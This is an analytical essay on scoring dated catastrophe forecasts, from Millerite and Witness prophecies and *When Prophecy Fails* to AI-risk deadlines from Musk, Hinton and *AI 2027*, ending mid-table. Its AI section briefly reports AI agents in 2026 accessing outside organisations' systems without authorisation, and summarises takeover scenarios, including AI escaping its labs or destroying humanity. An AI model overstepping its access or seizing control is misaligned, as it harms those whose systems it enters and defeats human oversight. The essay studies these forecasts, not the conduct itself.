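Someone who counts thirty warnings of one famine as thirty separate failures will conclude that the warnings were almost certainly baseless, even though one famine that didn't happen is only weak evidence of that. Counting thirty successes if the famine did happen would be the same mistake.

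The ten people still have ten separate records. If each had said 90 percent, each would deserve a score of 0.81, and a list of unreliable forecasters could fairly include them all. But having ten forecasters instead of one doesn't make the catastrophe's absence stronger evidence about the danger itself. Journalists who repeat one scientist's warning add even less, since they made no forecast of their own.

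Friedman and colleagues analyzed 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, an average of more than 2,300 per question. Forecasts on the same question are scored against the same outcome, so they are not independent. For this reason, the researchers used the number of questions as their sample size when they tested whether the losses from rounding could be due to chance.

Many real warnings are partly correlated. Suppose ten economists each give a 10 percent chance of famine in a different country, but each famine can happen only if the same monsoon fails. The monsoon has a 20 percent chance of failing, and if it does, each country has a 50 percent chance of famine. Every economist's forecast is then correct, yet the chance that all ten countries escape famine is about 80 percent, because the monsoon probably won't fail. The scorer should look for common causes before multiplying probabilities.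 Warnings that rely on the same computer model may also share an error, even if the disasters themselves are unrelated.

If a forecaster says every January that there is a 10 percent chance of war that year, ten peaceful years count as ten tests of her forecasts. If those forecasts were right, the probability of ten peaceful years was about 0.35. But if she says ten times in one year that there is a 10 percent chance of war by 2030, she has made only one forecast.

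### The forecast that nobody can collect on

Nobody would be left to reward a correct forecast of human extinction, which affects forecasters' incentives as well as the outcomes a track record can include. Suppose Ana believes that there is a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2050. If she could receive her Brier score whether or not extinction happened, she would get the best expected score by reporting 10 percent. But she will receive a score only if humanity survives, in which case reporting 10 percent earns a penalty of 0.01 and reporting zero earns none. Reporting zero gives her the best score whatever she believes, so a forecaster who cares only about her record should always say that extinction will not happen.

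Besides any reward from scores, an alarming forecast can bring immediate attention, and Rode and Fischbeck's search results suggest that confident forecasts may get more of it. People who want an audience therefore have a reason to sound certain. Those who want to protect their record have a reason to keep quiet about extinction, so published warnings may be less careful than the private opinions of the people who know most.

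Betting does not entirely solve the problem either. Since Ana cannot collect after the end of the world, a sceptic would have to pay her $1,000 now, and she would repay more if humanity survives to the deadline. If she puts the chance of extinction at 90 percent, she should be willing to repay up to $10,000, ignoring interest, which would be a strong sign of sincerity. If she puts it at 10 percent, her limit is $1,111. She would repay $1,344 on an ordinary ten-year loan of the same amount at 3 percent interest, so accepting a ten-year bet at that limit would reveal almost nothing about her opinion.

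A tally of extinction forecasts is biased in favour of reassurance. If the real chance of extinction had been 5 percent in each of the last six decades, humanity would still have had a 74 percent chance of surviving. Having survived, we would give a perfect record to everyone who had promised safety and a slightly worse one to someone who had correctly said "5 percent" each time. The perfect record is only weak evidence that there was no danger, because survival would be only about 1.4 times as likely with no danger as with a 5 percent risk each decade.

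Some people would go further and argue that survivors learn nothing from having survived, because they could not have observed anything else. If that is right, survival is neither evidence against the warnings nor evidence for the reassurances. A critic who uses this argument to dismiss the alarmists' misses as inevitable cannot also praise the optimists for being right.

The scorer will learn more from the same forecaster's predictions about disasters that leave survivors. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance that an engineered virus will kill everyone by 2050 should give at least as high a chance that one will kill 100 million people or more. If a virus kills that many but not everyone, the survivors can credit her forecast. If no such virus appears, a higher figure will hurt her score more than 10 percent would have.

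## Reinterpretation and new deadlines after a missed date

Some forecasters admit they were wrong when their date passes without a disaster. Others explain why the forecast hasn't failed, or announce a new date. Some of these explanations are true, so a scorer can't dismiss them all, but she needs a rule for how each one affects the score.

### What forecasters say after a miss

The simplest response to a missed date is to recalculate. William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated the date of Christ's return and the burning of the earth from the Book of Daniel, which says that a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He counted each day as a year, starting in 457 BC, and arrived at 1843. To be safe, he gave a range from 21 March 1843 to 21 March 1844. Tens of thousands of Americans believed him. When the range ended, Miller wrote "I confess my error, and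 acknowledge my disappointment", but he still thought the day was close. His followers noticed that there was no year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, which moved the end of the 2,300 years to 1844. One preacher in the movement used the Jewish calendar to fix the day as 22 October 1844, and Miller accepted this date about two weeks before it came.

After 22 October, some of the disappointed believers still held that the date was right, but decided that the sanctuary was in heaven and that Christ had begun to cleanse it there that day. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which grew out of this group, still teaches a version of this. Miller had forecast an event that everyone on earth would see, but no observation could disprove the new claim about heaven.

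Forecasters can also redefine a term. The founder of the Jehovah's Witnesses expected God's kingdom to replace human governments by 1914. The Witnesses later taught that Christ had begun to rule invisibly in that year, and that the visible end would come before the generation that saw the events of 1914 had died. In 1968 they estimated in one of their magazines that the youngest members of this generation had been about 15 in 1914. By 1984 they had extended the term, in another magazine, to babies born in 1914. In 1995, when those babies were 81, the Witnesses stopped using the generation to measure time. Since 2010 they have taught that the generation also includes later believers whose lives overlapped with those of believers who saw the events of 1914. One of these later believers who was 20 in 1990 could live until 2080.

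Another response to a missed date is to say that the disaster nearly happened. In December 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most if countries reached no agreement on nuclear tests and the arms race went on. Over the next ten years no country used a nuclear weapon in war and no accident caused a nuclear explosion, but the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in 1962.

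Snow's defenders could also say that his condition was not met, because three nuclear powers signed a treaty in 1963 that banned all tests except those underground. Snow had stated that condition in his original warning, while Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, added hers later. She had predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and had promised a rescue. When neither came, she announced that her small group of followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

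Finally, some forecasters say that only the timing was wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in that decade killed perhaps a few million. In a 2015 documentary, Ehrlich stood by the book's general message and said that ecologists think about timing very differently from other people. Even if that is true, he wrote the book for general readers and named a specific decade. By writing "in spite of any crash programs", he also ruled out the excuse that new crops and food aid prevented the famine.

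### Wrong experts and right experts

Political experts use many of the same explanations. For *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada to forecast the next five years in those countries, and interviewed them again when the five years were over. The experts rated their agreement with various statements about their forecasts. Higher figures in the table mean stronger agreement.

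| Statement | Experts who were wrong | Experts who were right |
|---|---|---|
| The timing was off | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| Background conditions had changed | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| They were confident in their reading of the situation | 6.5 | 6.8 |

The gap in the first row is not surprising, because someone whose forecast came true has little reason to complain about timing. The second row is more revealing, because both groups were judging whether conditions had changed in the same country over the same five years. Part of that gap may be legitimate, since people who made different forecasts relied on different conditions. But it also fits the simpler explanation that experts look for changed conditions when their forecasts fail.

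The third row suggests that the experts lost little confidence after being wrong. If a forecast follows from someone's understanding of a country, its failure should make her doubt that understanding. The pattern varied across the three countries, so the averages describe a general tendency rather than the behavior of every group of specialists.

Tetlock warned against treating all such defences as irrational, because some may be sound. A specialist who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union could argue that the attempted coup of August 1991 might have succeeded with more competent plotters. She may be right, and historians can't rerun that week to check. Likewise, a forecaster who was right may have been lucky, although she has no reason to say so in the interviews.

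When an expert defends a missed forecast, a scorer can check whether she accepts the same defence from her opponents and whether her forecast named the relevant condition. The scorer can't settle the matter by judging how sincere she sounds.

### Did Dorothy Martin's followers double down?

Probably the best-known study of failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers posed as believers to join Martin's group. Martin had promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers on the day before the flood. No saucers came at any of several appointed times, and early on 21 December she reported receiving a message that the flood had been cancelled, which became known as the Christmas message.

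Festinger and his colleagues reported that the group had avoided publicity before the missed date and eagerly sought it afterwards. They concluded that committed believers who have each other's support may respond to a failed prophecy by believing more strongly and recruiting others. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Festinger published the following year. According to this theory, people who hold conflicting beliefs feel discomfort and try to reduce it.

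The researchers' notes, which recently became available, contradict much of this account. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, found that Martin and her followers had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. A magazine printed two letters about the prophecy in the autumn of 1954, and the group planned a book. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken noted "a great deal of proselytizing".

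The book also treated similar events differently depending on their date. A man selling cemetery plots visited Martin in early December, and she and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at one predicted time, she lectured an Air Force sergeant for about an hour and a half. Kelly points out that Festinger and his colleagues presented the first conversation as part of a period of little recruiting and the second as an example of vigorous recruiting.

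The researchers also influenced the group far more than they admitted. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When no saucer came, he ridiculed Martin's first explanation and left the house. He then returned and said that all his doubts were gone, which cheered Martin up, and she wrote the Christmas message. Kelly concludes that Riecken drove the whole episode. The notes show that Riecken prompted the final version, but Martin had already produced one explanation, so she might well have found another without him.

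Kelly also argues that belief in the prophecy collapsed. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting, and the group soon broke up. Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she had not really expected to be picked up physically. Her most important follower, Charles Laughead, suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Martin taught new students for decades, and her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the flood prophecy or the Christmas message.

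The remark about lifted spirits is closer to the Adventist reading of 1844 than to an admission of error, because it keeps the claim of a rescue but makes the rescue invisible. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* likewise describes Martin's change of position as more nuanced than a simple admission. It also quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who thinks Kelly focuses too much on recruiting and should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened. Kelly replies in effect that this is the wrong belief to measure. Festinger and his colleagues argued only that the Millerites should have given up their own sect's claim, not Christianity, so continued belief in UFOs doesn't show that belief in the flood survived.

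QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), by the psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones, responds to a magazine article that cited the group's break-up as evidence against the theory. Harmon-Jones says the theory never predicted that belief always grows stronger after a miss, or that it stays stronger, because Festinger and his colleagues had set out five conditions in 1956. This is a fair defence of the theory, since the conditions were published long before the criticism, but it doesn't show that the book was right to report that belief grew stronger in Martin's group. Harmon-Jones also cites a 1975 experiment in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God then expressed a stronger belief that he was. The experiment supports the psychological mechanism but can't show what happens to a congregation over several years.

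Scholars also disagree about what usually happens to groups after a failed prophecy. Dawson (1999) found seventeen further studies of at least twelve religious groups, with mixed results. He concluded that many groups survive, though for more complicated reasons than Festinger's team had thought. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, reviews the case studies and concludes that the most common outcome is the end of the group. Groups that survive are also easier to find and study than groups that vanish, so the literature probably makes survival look more common than it is. The archival paper gives examples of errors in earlier surveys, one of which cited five groups as survivors even though two had broken up immediately, one had lost many members, and nobody could verify what had happened to another.

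Kelly finds that groups whose prophecies rest on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better after a missed date than groups that rely on a leader's private revelations. This fits the two histories above. A Millerite could decide that Miller had misread Daniel and still keep the Bible and most of his religion, but Martin's followers had learned of the flood only from her.

Whether a movement survives a missed date doesn't affect the verdict on its forecast. The Seventh-day Adventist Church has more than 20 million members and Martin's group fell apart within weeks, but Christ did not visibly return in 1844 and no flood devastated North America in 1954. A movement can also collapse for reasons unrelated to its forecasts, such as a lawsuit or the death of its leader. Researchers who study survival learn how people react to a failed forecast, but the scorer has to establish separately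 that the forecast failed.

### Judging the old claim and the new one

The scorer judges the original claim at its original deadline, using the words its author published before that deadline. Only a condition the author stated beforehand can void the claim. Anything the author says after the deadline is a new claim in the same forecast series, with its own publication date.

| Later explanation | Verdict on the original claim | Status of the new claim |
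|---|---|---|
| Christ will come on 22 October 1844 | Failed on 21 March 1844 | Failed on 22 October 1844 |
| Christ began cleansing a sanctuary in heaven | Failed on 22 October 1844 | Unscorable |
| The generation of 1914 includes people who overlapped with it | Failed if its youngest members were 15 in 1914; barely open if they were babies | Open |
| God called off the flood because of the group's light | Failed on 21 December 1954 | Unscorable |
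| The famine is still coming, but later | Failed at the end of 1979 | Unscorable without a date |

Whether the Witnesses' original claim has failed depends on who counts as part of the 1914 generation. Anyone who was 15 in 1914 would be about 127 in 2026, older than anybody on record. A baby born in 1914 would be about 112, and a few people do reach that age. The Witnesses changed the definition of "generation" before the widest version of their deadline had passed. The change doesn't extend that deadline, so the original claim still fails when the last person born in 1914 dies.

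Snow's forecast is harder to judge because its condition is ambiguous. If any agreement on tests was enough to avert the catastrophe he predicted, the 1963 treaty makes the claim void. If the condition required a real limit on the arms race, the claim failed, because both superpowers had more warheads in 1970 than in 1960. The scorer should report both verdicts and the reading each depends on, but doesn't have to decide whether the treaty made war less likely.

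Under this rule, a forecast that missed its date still counts as failed even if a later recalculation is correct. Miller told the public to expect Christ by 21 March, and that forecast failed, although his followers were right that there was no year zero and 1844 was a better answer to the problem he had set himself. Similarly, if an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse by a certain date and finds a misplaced decimal point after it stays up, she should publish the correction, but her original warning has still failed.

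A forecast still counts as failed if the forecaster admits the error, but the admission affects the forecaster's credibility. Miller gave people some reason to trust his honesty when he admitted his mistake in the spring of 1844, but they had less reason to trust his method after he endorsed another exact date within months.

*The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026), an article about the Greek historian Herodotus, objects that a prophecy itself can never prove false, only a specific expectation based on a particular interpretation of it. Herodotus tells of King Croesus, who heard from the oracle at Delphi that he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. He attacked and destroyed his own empire. The oracle could say that Croesus had misunderstood, because the prophecy didn't specify which empire.

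That is a good reason to call the oracle's statement unscorable, but Miller's forecast can still be scored. Daniel's sentence about 2,300 days may be compatible with any history. Miller added an interpretation, a starting year and a visible event, and his version failed. If a forecaster says that her prophecy was true and that she misread it, the scorer can leave the prophecy unscored and record her reading as a failure.

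### Partial credit for being almost right

An ordinary Brier score makes no allowance for near misses. In 1995, Quebec voters rejected a sovereignty proposal by 50.6 to 49.4 percent. A forecaster who had given the separatists a 90 percent chance of winning would get the same score as if they had received only 5 percent of the vote.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock tries out a fuzzy-set adjustment, which lets an event count as having partly happened. In ordinary set theory an event either belongs to the set of things that happened or it doesn't. In a fuzzy set it can belong to some degree between 0 and 1, and the score uses that degree as the outcome. Suppose a scorer gives the narrow defeat in Quebec a value of 0.4 instead of 0, and would have given an equally narrow victory 0.6 instead of 1. Two forecasters would then receive these scores:

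| Forecast of a separatist victory | Narrow defeat, ordinary score | Narrow defeat, adjusted | Narrow victory, ordinary score | Narrow victory, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Adjusting scores for close calls raises the score of the forecaster who was wrong and lowers the score of the one who was right. If the scorer does this only when a warning fails, forecasters risk little by issuing alarming forecasts, because they get partial credit for a close call and full credit for a disaster. Sceptics should also get partial credit when a disaster happens by a narrow margin, and should lose some credit when one is narrowly avoided.

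People don't apply this standard evenly to their own forecasts. In a 1998 paper subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right", Tetlock found that experts tended to accept that history had nearly gone differently when this protected their forecasts, and to reject the idea when it threatened their theories. Whoever decides how near a miss was should therefore not know which forecaster will benefit.

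Adjusting scores for near-misses changes what a forecaster should report, even if the adjustment is even-handed. Suppose she believes that a famine has a 10 percent chance of happening and that a near-famine, which the scorer will count as 0.4, has a 20 percent chance. Her best report is the average outcome she expects, which is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 18 percent. A reader who takes this as the probability of famine will think famine is almost twice as likely as she does. The scorer can avoid the confusion by keeping the ordinary verdict and score and printing the adjusted score beside them.

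Someone who cites close calls as evidence of danger also has to accept calm decades as evidence of safety. Suppose a pessimist gives the next decade a 20 percent chance of nuclear war, a 50 percent chance of a close call without war and a 30 percent chance of neither, while a sceptic gives these outcomes 1, 10 and 89 percent. A close call without war would favour the pessimist's view by 5 to 1, and a decade with neither would favour the sceptic's by about 3 to 1.

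The scorer also needs to define close calls before counting them. Quebec's referendum had a clear vote margin, but there is no comparable measure for a false alarm at a missile base, and historians disagree about how close each such incident came to war.

### Changing a forecast before the deadline

A forecaster who revises her forecast while the outcome is still uncertain risks a worse score, but one who revises it after the deadline does not. So the scorer should reward revisions made before the deadline if they turn out to be right, and ignore later ones when scoring the original forecast.

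Time-averaged scoring does this. The scorer works out the Brier score of whichever forecast was in force on each day and takes the average over the whole period. Suppose a forecaster gives famine a 70 percent chance of happening within ten years. After four years she lowers the figure to 20 percent, and no famine comes. Her score is 0.49 for the first four years and 0.04 for the other six:

> (4 × 0.49 + 6 × 0.04) ÷ 10 = 0.22

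If she had stayed at 70 percent throughout, she would have scored 0.49, and if she had said 20 percent from the start, 0.04. If she had waited until the last year to revise her forecast, she would have scored 0.445, only slightly better than if she had never revised it. If famine had come on the last day of the ten years, her early revision would have worsened her score from 0.09 to 0.42.

Part of her revision in the fourth year reflected the time that had passed. If the hazard rate is constant and the chance of famine over ten years is 70 percent, then after four years without famine, the chance for the remaining six is 51 percent. Only the drop from 51 to 20 percent reflects a new opinion. A forecaster who keeps repeating "70 percent by the deadline" as the deadline approaches is implying that the danger is growing.

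If the disaster happens early, the average score covers only the time until it happens. Comparisons between forecasters should also cover the same days. Otherwise, someone who joins in the final month and forecasts 1 percent will look better than someone who answered a much harder question ten years earlier.

A prediction stated without a probability leaves nothing to average, but its author can still withdraw it. If a preacher announces in 2020 that the world will end in 2030 and takes it back in 2023, the claim still fails in 2030, because it was false whether or not he still believed it. The entry should add "withdrawn in 2023", and anyone compiling a list of unreliable forecasters should judge him less harshly than someone who never withdrew the claim. Later editions of *The Population Bomb* changed the date of the great famine from "the 1970s" to "the 1970s and 1980s". The first edition's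 claim failed at the end of 1979, and the revised claim failed at the end of 1989.

A new date may not be a revision of the forecast. Suppose someone believes in 2000 that a catastrophe has a constant hazard rate and a median wait of 20 years, so her median date is 2020. If nothing has happened by 2010, the same belief gives a median date of 2030, and if nothing has happened by 2020, it gives 2040. Each new date follows from her original forecast, though critics will say that the end is always 20 years away. She may still be at fault for not doubting the hazard rate after two decades without a catastrophe.

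The scorer can test for this by calculating what the old forecast implied about later dates. At a constant hazard, an 80 percent chance over ten years implies that, after five years without a catastrophe, the chance is 55 percent over the remaining five years and 80 percent over the next ten. A forecaster who says "80 percent within ten years" again at that point has not changed her view. Miller could not defend himself this way, because he had put all his confidence on a single year and had not forecast what would follow if it passed. The same test applies to researchers who revise their AI forecasts before a date arrives.

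### Scoring a forecast series

When a forecaster keeps announcing new dates, her misses can add up to strong evidence against her. Suppose she gives an 80 percent chance of famine in the 1990s. None comes, so she gives the same chance for the 2000s, and then for the 2010s. If all three figures were right, the probability of three decades without famine was 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. A sceptic who gave each decade a 2 percent chance of famine would have put that probability at 0.94. A reader who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now be less than 1 percent confident in the forecaster's figures.

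The scorer can multiply these probabilities because each forecast covers a new decade and already takes the earlier quiet ones into account. If the periods overlap, multiplying the full ten-year probabilities is wrong. Suppose the forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years, replaces that forecast after five years with another 80 percent over ten, replaces the second with a third on the same terms after five more, and lets the third run its full ten years. If no catastrophe occurs, twenty quiet years have passed. At a constant hazard, the first two forecasts each implied a 45 percent chance that their five years in force would stay quiet, and the third implied a 20 percent chance for its ten years. The product is 0.04. A critic who counted three complete misses, as if thirty years had passed, would get 0.008, a fifth of the correct figure.

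Three misses clearly show that the forecaster was overconfident in giving famine an 80 percent chance each decade, but they leave some room for a serious risk. If the true chance was 40 percent each decade, the probability of three decades without famine was 0.22. That is 27 times the probability under the forecaster's figures and about a quarter of the probability under the sceptic's.

The figure of 0.008 is much stronger evidence if the scorer chose the forecaster before looking at the results. Among 125 forecasters whose 80 percent claims are perfectly calibrated, one will on average miss three times in a row, so a journalist who searches thousands of forecasters for the worst record will find some who were merely unlucky.

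Each claim in a series must also come from the same source. The preacher who named 22 October 1844 started his own series, and the date became part of Miller's only when Miller accepted it. A critic who combines the dates of every Adventist preacher will get a long list of failed predictions, but no one person made all of them. However, if a forecaster endorses a new date or asks people to act on it, it counts as part of her record even if a colleague announced it.

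A record for Miller would therefore list two dated claims, one that failed on 21 March 1844 and one that failed on 22 October 1844. The claim about heaven belongs in the record of the believers who made it, since Miller never accepted it. When a source moves from dated claims to unscorable ones, the scorer should list both kinds. Otherwise the series will seem to end with the last failure, and a reader won't notice that the warning has continued in a form that can no longer fail.

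## AI-risk claims with a date

Several well-known warnings about AI include a date, so a scorer can judge them by the same rules as Miller's and Ehrlich's. She first has to establish whether the date is the year AI reaches a certain level of ability, the year it causes a disaster, or the last moment people can prevent one.

### What the date is for

Most dated forecasts in the debate about AI are about capabilities rather than disasters. For example, in 2024 the entrepreneur Elon Musk predicted that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year", which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. The AI company Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposes testing that forecast by whether AI can advance AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as research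 goes with human labour.

A disaster also requires the AI to be dangerous and people to fail to stop it. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task, a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and, if it arrives, a 50 percent chance of taking control from humanity. If 2030 ends without superintelligence, that is some evidence against her 60 percent estimate, but her 50 percent estimate remains untested. If superintelligence arrives in 2028 and does no harm, she was right about the technology, but the outcome counts against her 50 percent estimate.

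A deadline for action can pass without any visible event. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several things people may mean when they say how much time is left, including the time until AI has a particular capability, until humans can no longer change the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. He expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, so even a careful observer might not know when it was gone.

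The table shows how the best-known dated claims stood at the end of 2026.

| Claim | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2014 | "Something seriously dangerous" | November 2024 | None given | None | Failed on the best-supported reading |
| Yudkowsky's side of a bet, 2017 | AI leaves no humans on Earth's surface | 1 January 2030 | None given | None | Open |
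| Hinton, 2024 | Human extinction | December 2054 | 10–20% | None | Open |
| Hinton, 2026 | The last chance to act passes | September 2027 | "Perhaps" | None | Open, but hard to score |
| *AI 2027*, darker ending | AI kills humanity | Mid-2030 | None for the ending | Companies race ahead | Open |
| *AI 2027* authors, November 2026 | AI can replace human AI researchers | End of 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Open |

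### Musk's ten years

In November 2014 Musk wrote in a comment on an article on the website Edge that AI was advancing incredibly fast and that "the risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe", adding "10 years at most." The comment soon disappeared, but readers had copied it, and *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a forum discussion from the same week, reproduces it. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reports that he had meant it to stay private. The forecast still counts because deleting the comment did not withdraw it.

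Business Insider printed the comment in *ELON MUSK*, under the headline that killer robots would be here within five years. The headline leaves out the word "risk" and the ten-year limit, and replaces a vague danger with a specific one. The headline's claim failed in November 2019, when Musk's ten-year limit still had five years to run. One participant in the forum discussion later declared Musk's prediction wrong, although the discussion also includes a reminder that the ten years had not yet passed.

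The phrase "something seriously dangerous" is too vague to score by itself. Participants in the discussion suggested events that might qualify, including software that floods anonymous networks with spam and mass unemployment caused by bots. One said the possibilities ranged from the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed, to the end of the world. If an event like the flash crash were enough, Musk would have been forecasting a kind of event that had happened four years earlier.

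Judging by the rest of his comment, Musk probably had a narrower danger in mind, an AI of great general ability that its makers could not control. He excluded "narrow AI", which is software built for one kind of task. He also wrote that the leading companies believed they could control "digital superintelligences" and keep bad ones from escaping into the internet, but that this remained to be seen.

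No event before late 2024 meets that threshold. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, but its software was narrow AI. Criminals used chatbots to write fraudulent messages, but people ran the fraud. The claim failed on this reading, even if Musk predicted only a risk and gave no odds. There could be no risk of a superintelligence escaping until one existed, and no company had built one by November 2024. A scorer who can't tell from the context which event Musk meant should call the claim unscorable, since no reading makes it an impressive success.

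In 2026 AI agents, which are systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves, accessed the systems of outside organisations without authorisation. This is closer to what Musk feared than anything that happened before his deadline, but it came more than a year too late. It would count under the 30 percent margin that Mullins allowed, which extends the ten-year limit by three years, to November 2027. But Mullins used that margin for forecasts of when an event would happen, and Musk's "10 years at most" was a maximum, which already includes a margin of error.

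The incidents can still affect a reader's opinion of the broader theory that developers may lose control of their systems. One participant in the 2014 discussion dismissed the idea of AI agents escaping their labs and killing people as bad science fiction. The incidents are evidence against his belief that developers would keep their agents contained, but not against his belief that the agents wouldn't kill anyone.

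### Bets on the end of the world

The economist Bryan Caplan, who finds fears of an AI apocalypse fanciful, published the terms of a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn of one (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.

Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth, even if AI has killed 99 percent of humanity. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world. A clairvoyant could easily settle a bet on these terms, but they exclude some of the outcomes people fear from AI.

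If money earned no interest, Yudkowsky's agreement to repay twice what he received would imply that he gave the world at least an even chance of ending by 2030. But at 2 percent a year above inflation, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years, and he would break even at a 35 percent chance of doom (0.65 × $200 is about $129). At 5.5 percent, he would break even if the chance were zero. Caplan himself calls the deal primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent.

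Even the 35 percent figure holds only if Yudkowsky wanted to make money. In a comment below the announcement, he explained that he had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning. He asked Caplan to bet on humanity's survival to exploit Caplan's luck. He added that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", although he admitted that surviving until 2030 had seemed like the most he could reasonably ask for. If people are alive on 1 January 2030, a scorer can record that he lost the bet but shouldn't record that he forecast the end of the world by that date.

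Caplan made a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who supports a pause in AI development. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Colbourn had also accepted a €10,000 bet that AI would kill everyone by the end of 2027. In a comment on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn says he "made an exception on timelines" to get that bet agreed and would have preferred a five-year limit.

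Colbourn has also said he thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, was up to five years away and had about a 90 percent chance of leading to doom. He will lose his bet if 2027 ends without a catastrophe, but he wanted a later date and accepted this one as a compromise. A scorer should therefore use his stated figures rather than the date of the bet.

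### Hinton's probability and his deadline

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to modern AI. In December 2024 a BBC interviewer asked whether he still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten, and he said 10 to 20 percent. Newspapers reported this as the chance of human extinction within 30 years. If they described the event and the period correctly, the claim is open until December 2054.

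Spread evenly over the 30 years, Hinton's figures give a hazard rate of 0.35 to 0.74 percent a year, so two years without extinction are almost no evidence against them. Even after 30 years without extinction, a reader who had started at even odds between Hinton's figures and a claim that extinction was impossible would still be at least 44 percent confident in Hinton's figures. The forecast's Brier score would then be 0.01 to 0.04. Anyone who already lists this forecast among failed predictions of doom has ignored both its deadline and its probability.

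Hinton had predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years. That capability forecast will have failed if no such AI exists by 2043, but the extinction forecast will still have 11 years left.

In September 2026 Hinton said that there was perhaps a year left to act. He was giving a deadline for preventing a disaster rather than a date for the disaster itself, so the remark won't have failed if nobody acts and humanity is still alive in October 2027. It would be wrong if people first acted in 2029 and the action worked. But it would be hard to show that the action had worked, since there might have been no disaster to prevent.

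The deadline also doesn't mean that Hinton thinks extinction is nearly certain. If he still puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent, he must think either that people will probably act in time or that humanity will probably survive even if they don't. He may also have changed his estimate since 2024. An interviewer could settle this by asking him how likely extinction is if September 2027 passes without action.

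### Is *AI 2027* a forecast?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario of how AI might develop from 2025 onwards. During 2027, AI systems automate coding and then AI research, and quickly design increasingly intelligent successors. The scenario has two endings. In one, the developers slow down and humanity survives. In the other, AI destroys humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, as summarised in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

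The year in the title is therefore the date of a capability. Someone who declares on 1 January 2028 that the scenario has failed because people are still alive will be more than two years early. The scenario also doesn't predict doom outright, because humanity survives in one of its endings.

AI 2027 describes itself as both a scenario and a forecast. It calls the story a "best guess" and gives "predictive accuracy" as the goal, but also says that the story shows only one of many possible futures. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland explains that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, although vaguer claims are more likely to be true. If a story has 20 independent details and each has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 12 percent. A scorer should therefore judge the predictions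 one at a time, since even an excellent forecaster would very likely get some part of such a story wrong.

*AI 2027* sets the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027, but its authors did not think it would probably happen that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which co-author Scott Alexander published alongside the scenario, says that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the event moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year, the single most likely one, and because "it would be annoying to change".

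The modal year, meaning the single most likely year, can have a fairly low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance of happening by the end of 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 17 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later years. Her modal year is 2027 and her median falls in 2029, but she gives the event only a 30 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

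In November 2025 a note was added to the scenario's website explaining that 2027 had been the authors' modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander had given the same explanation in April 2025, and the deadline was still two years away when the note appeared, so it was not an excuse made after a miss, though it resembles one. Critics can reasonably complain that a title with one year in it misled casual readers, but that complaint is about presentation and doesn't change the probability that a scorer should use.

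### Five revisions before the deadline

The authors have continued to revise their dates through the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario.

| Announced | Estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion | From 2027 to 2028 |
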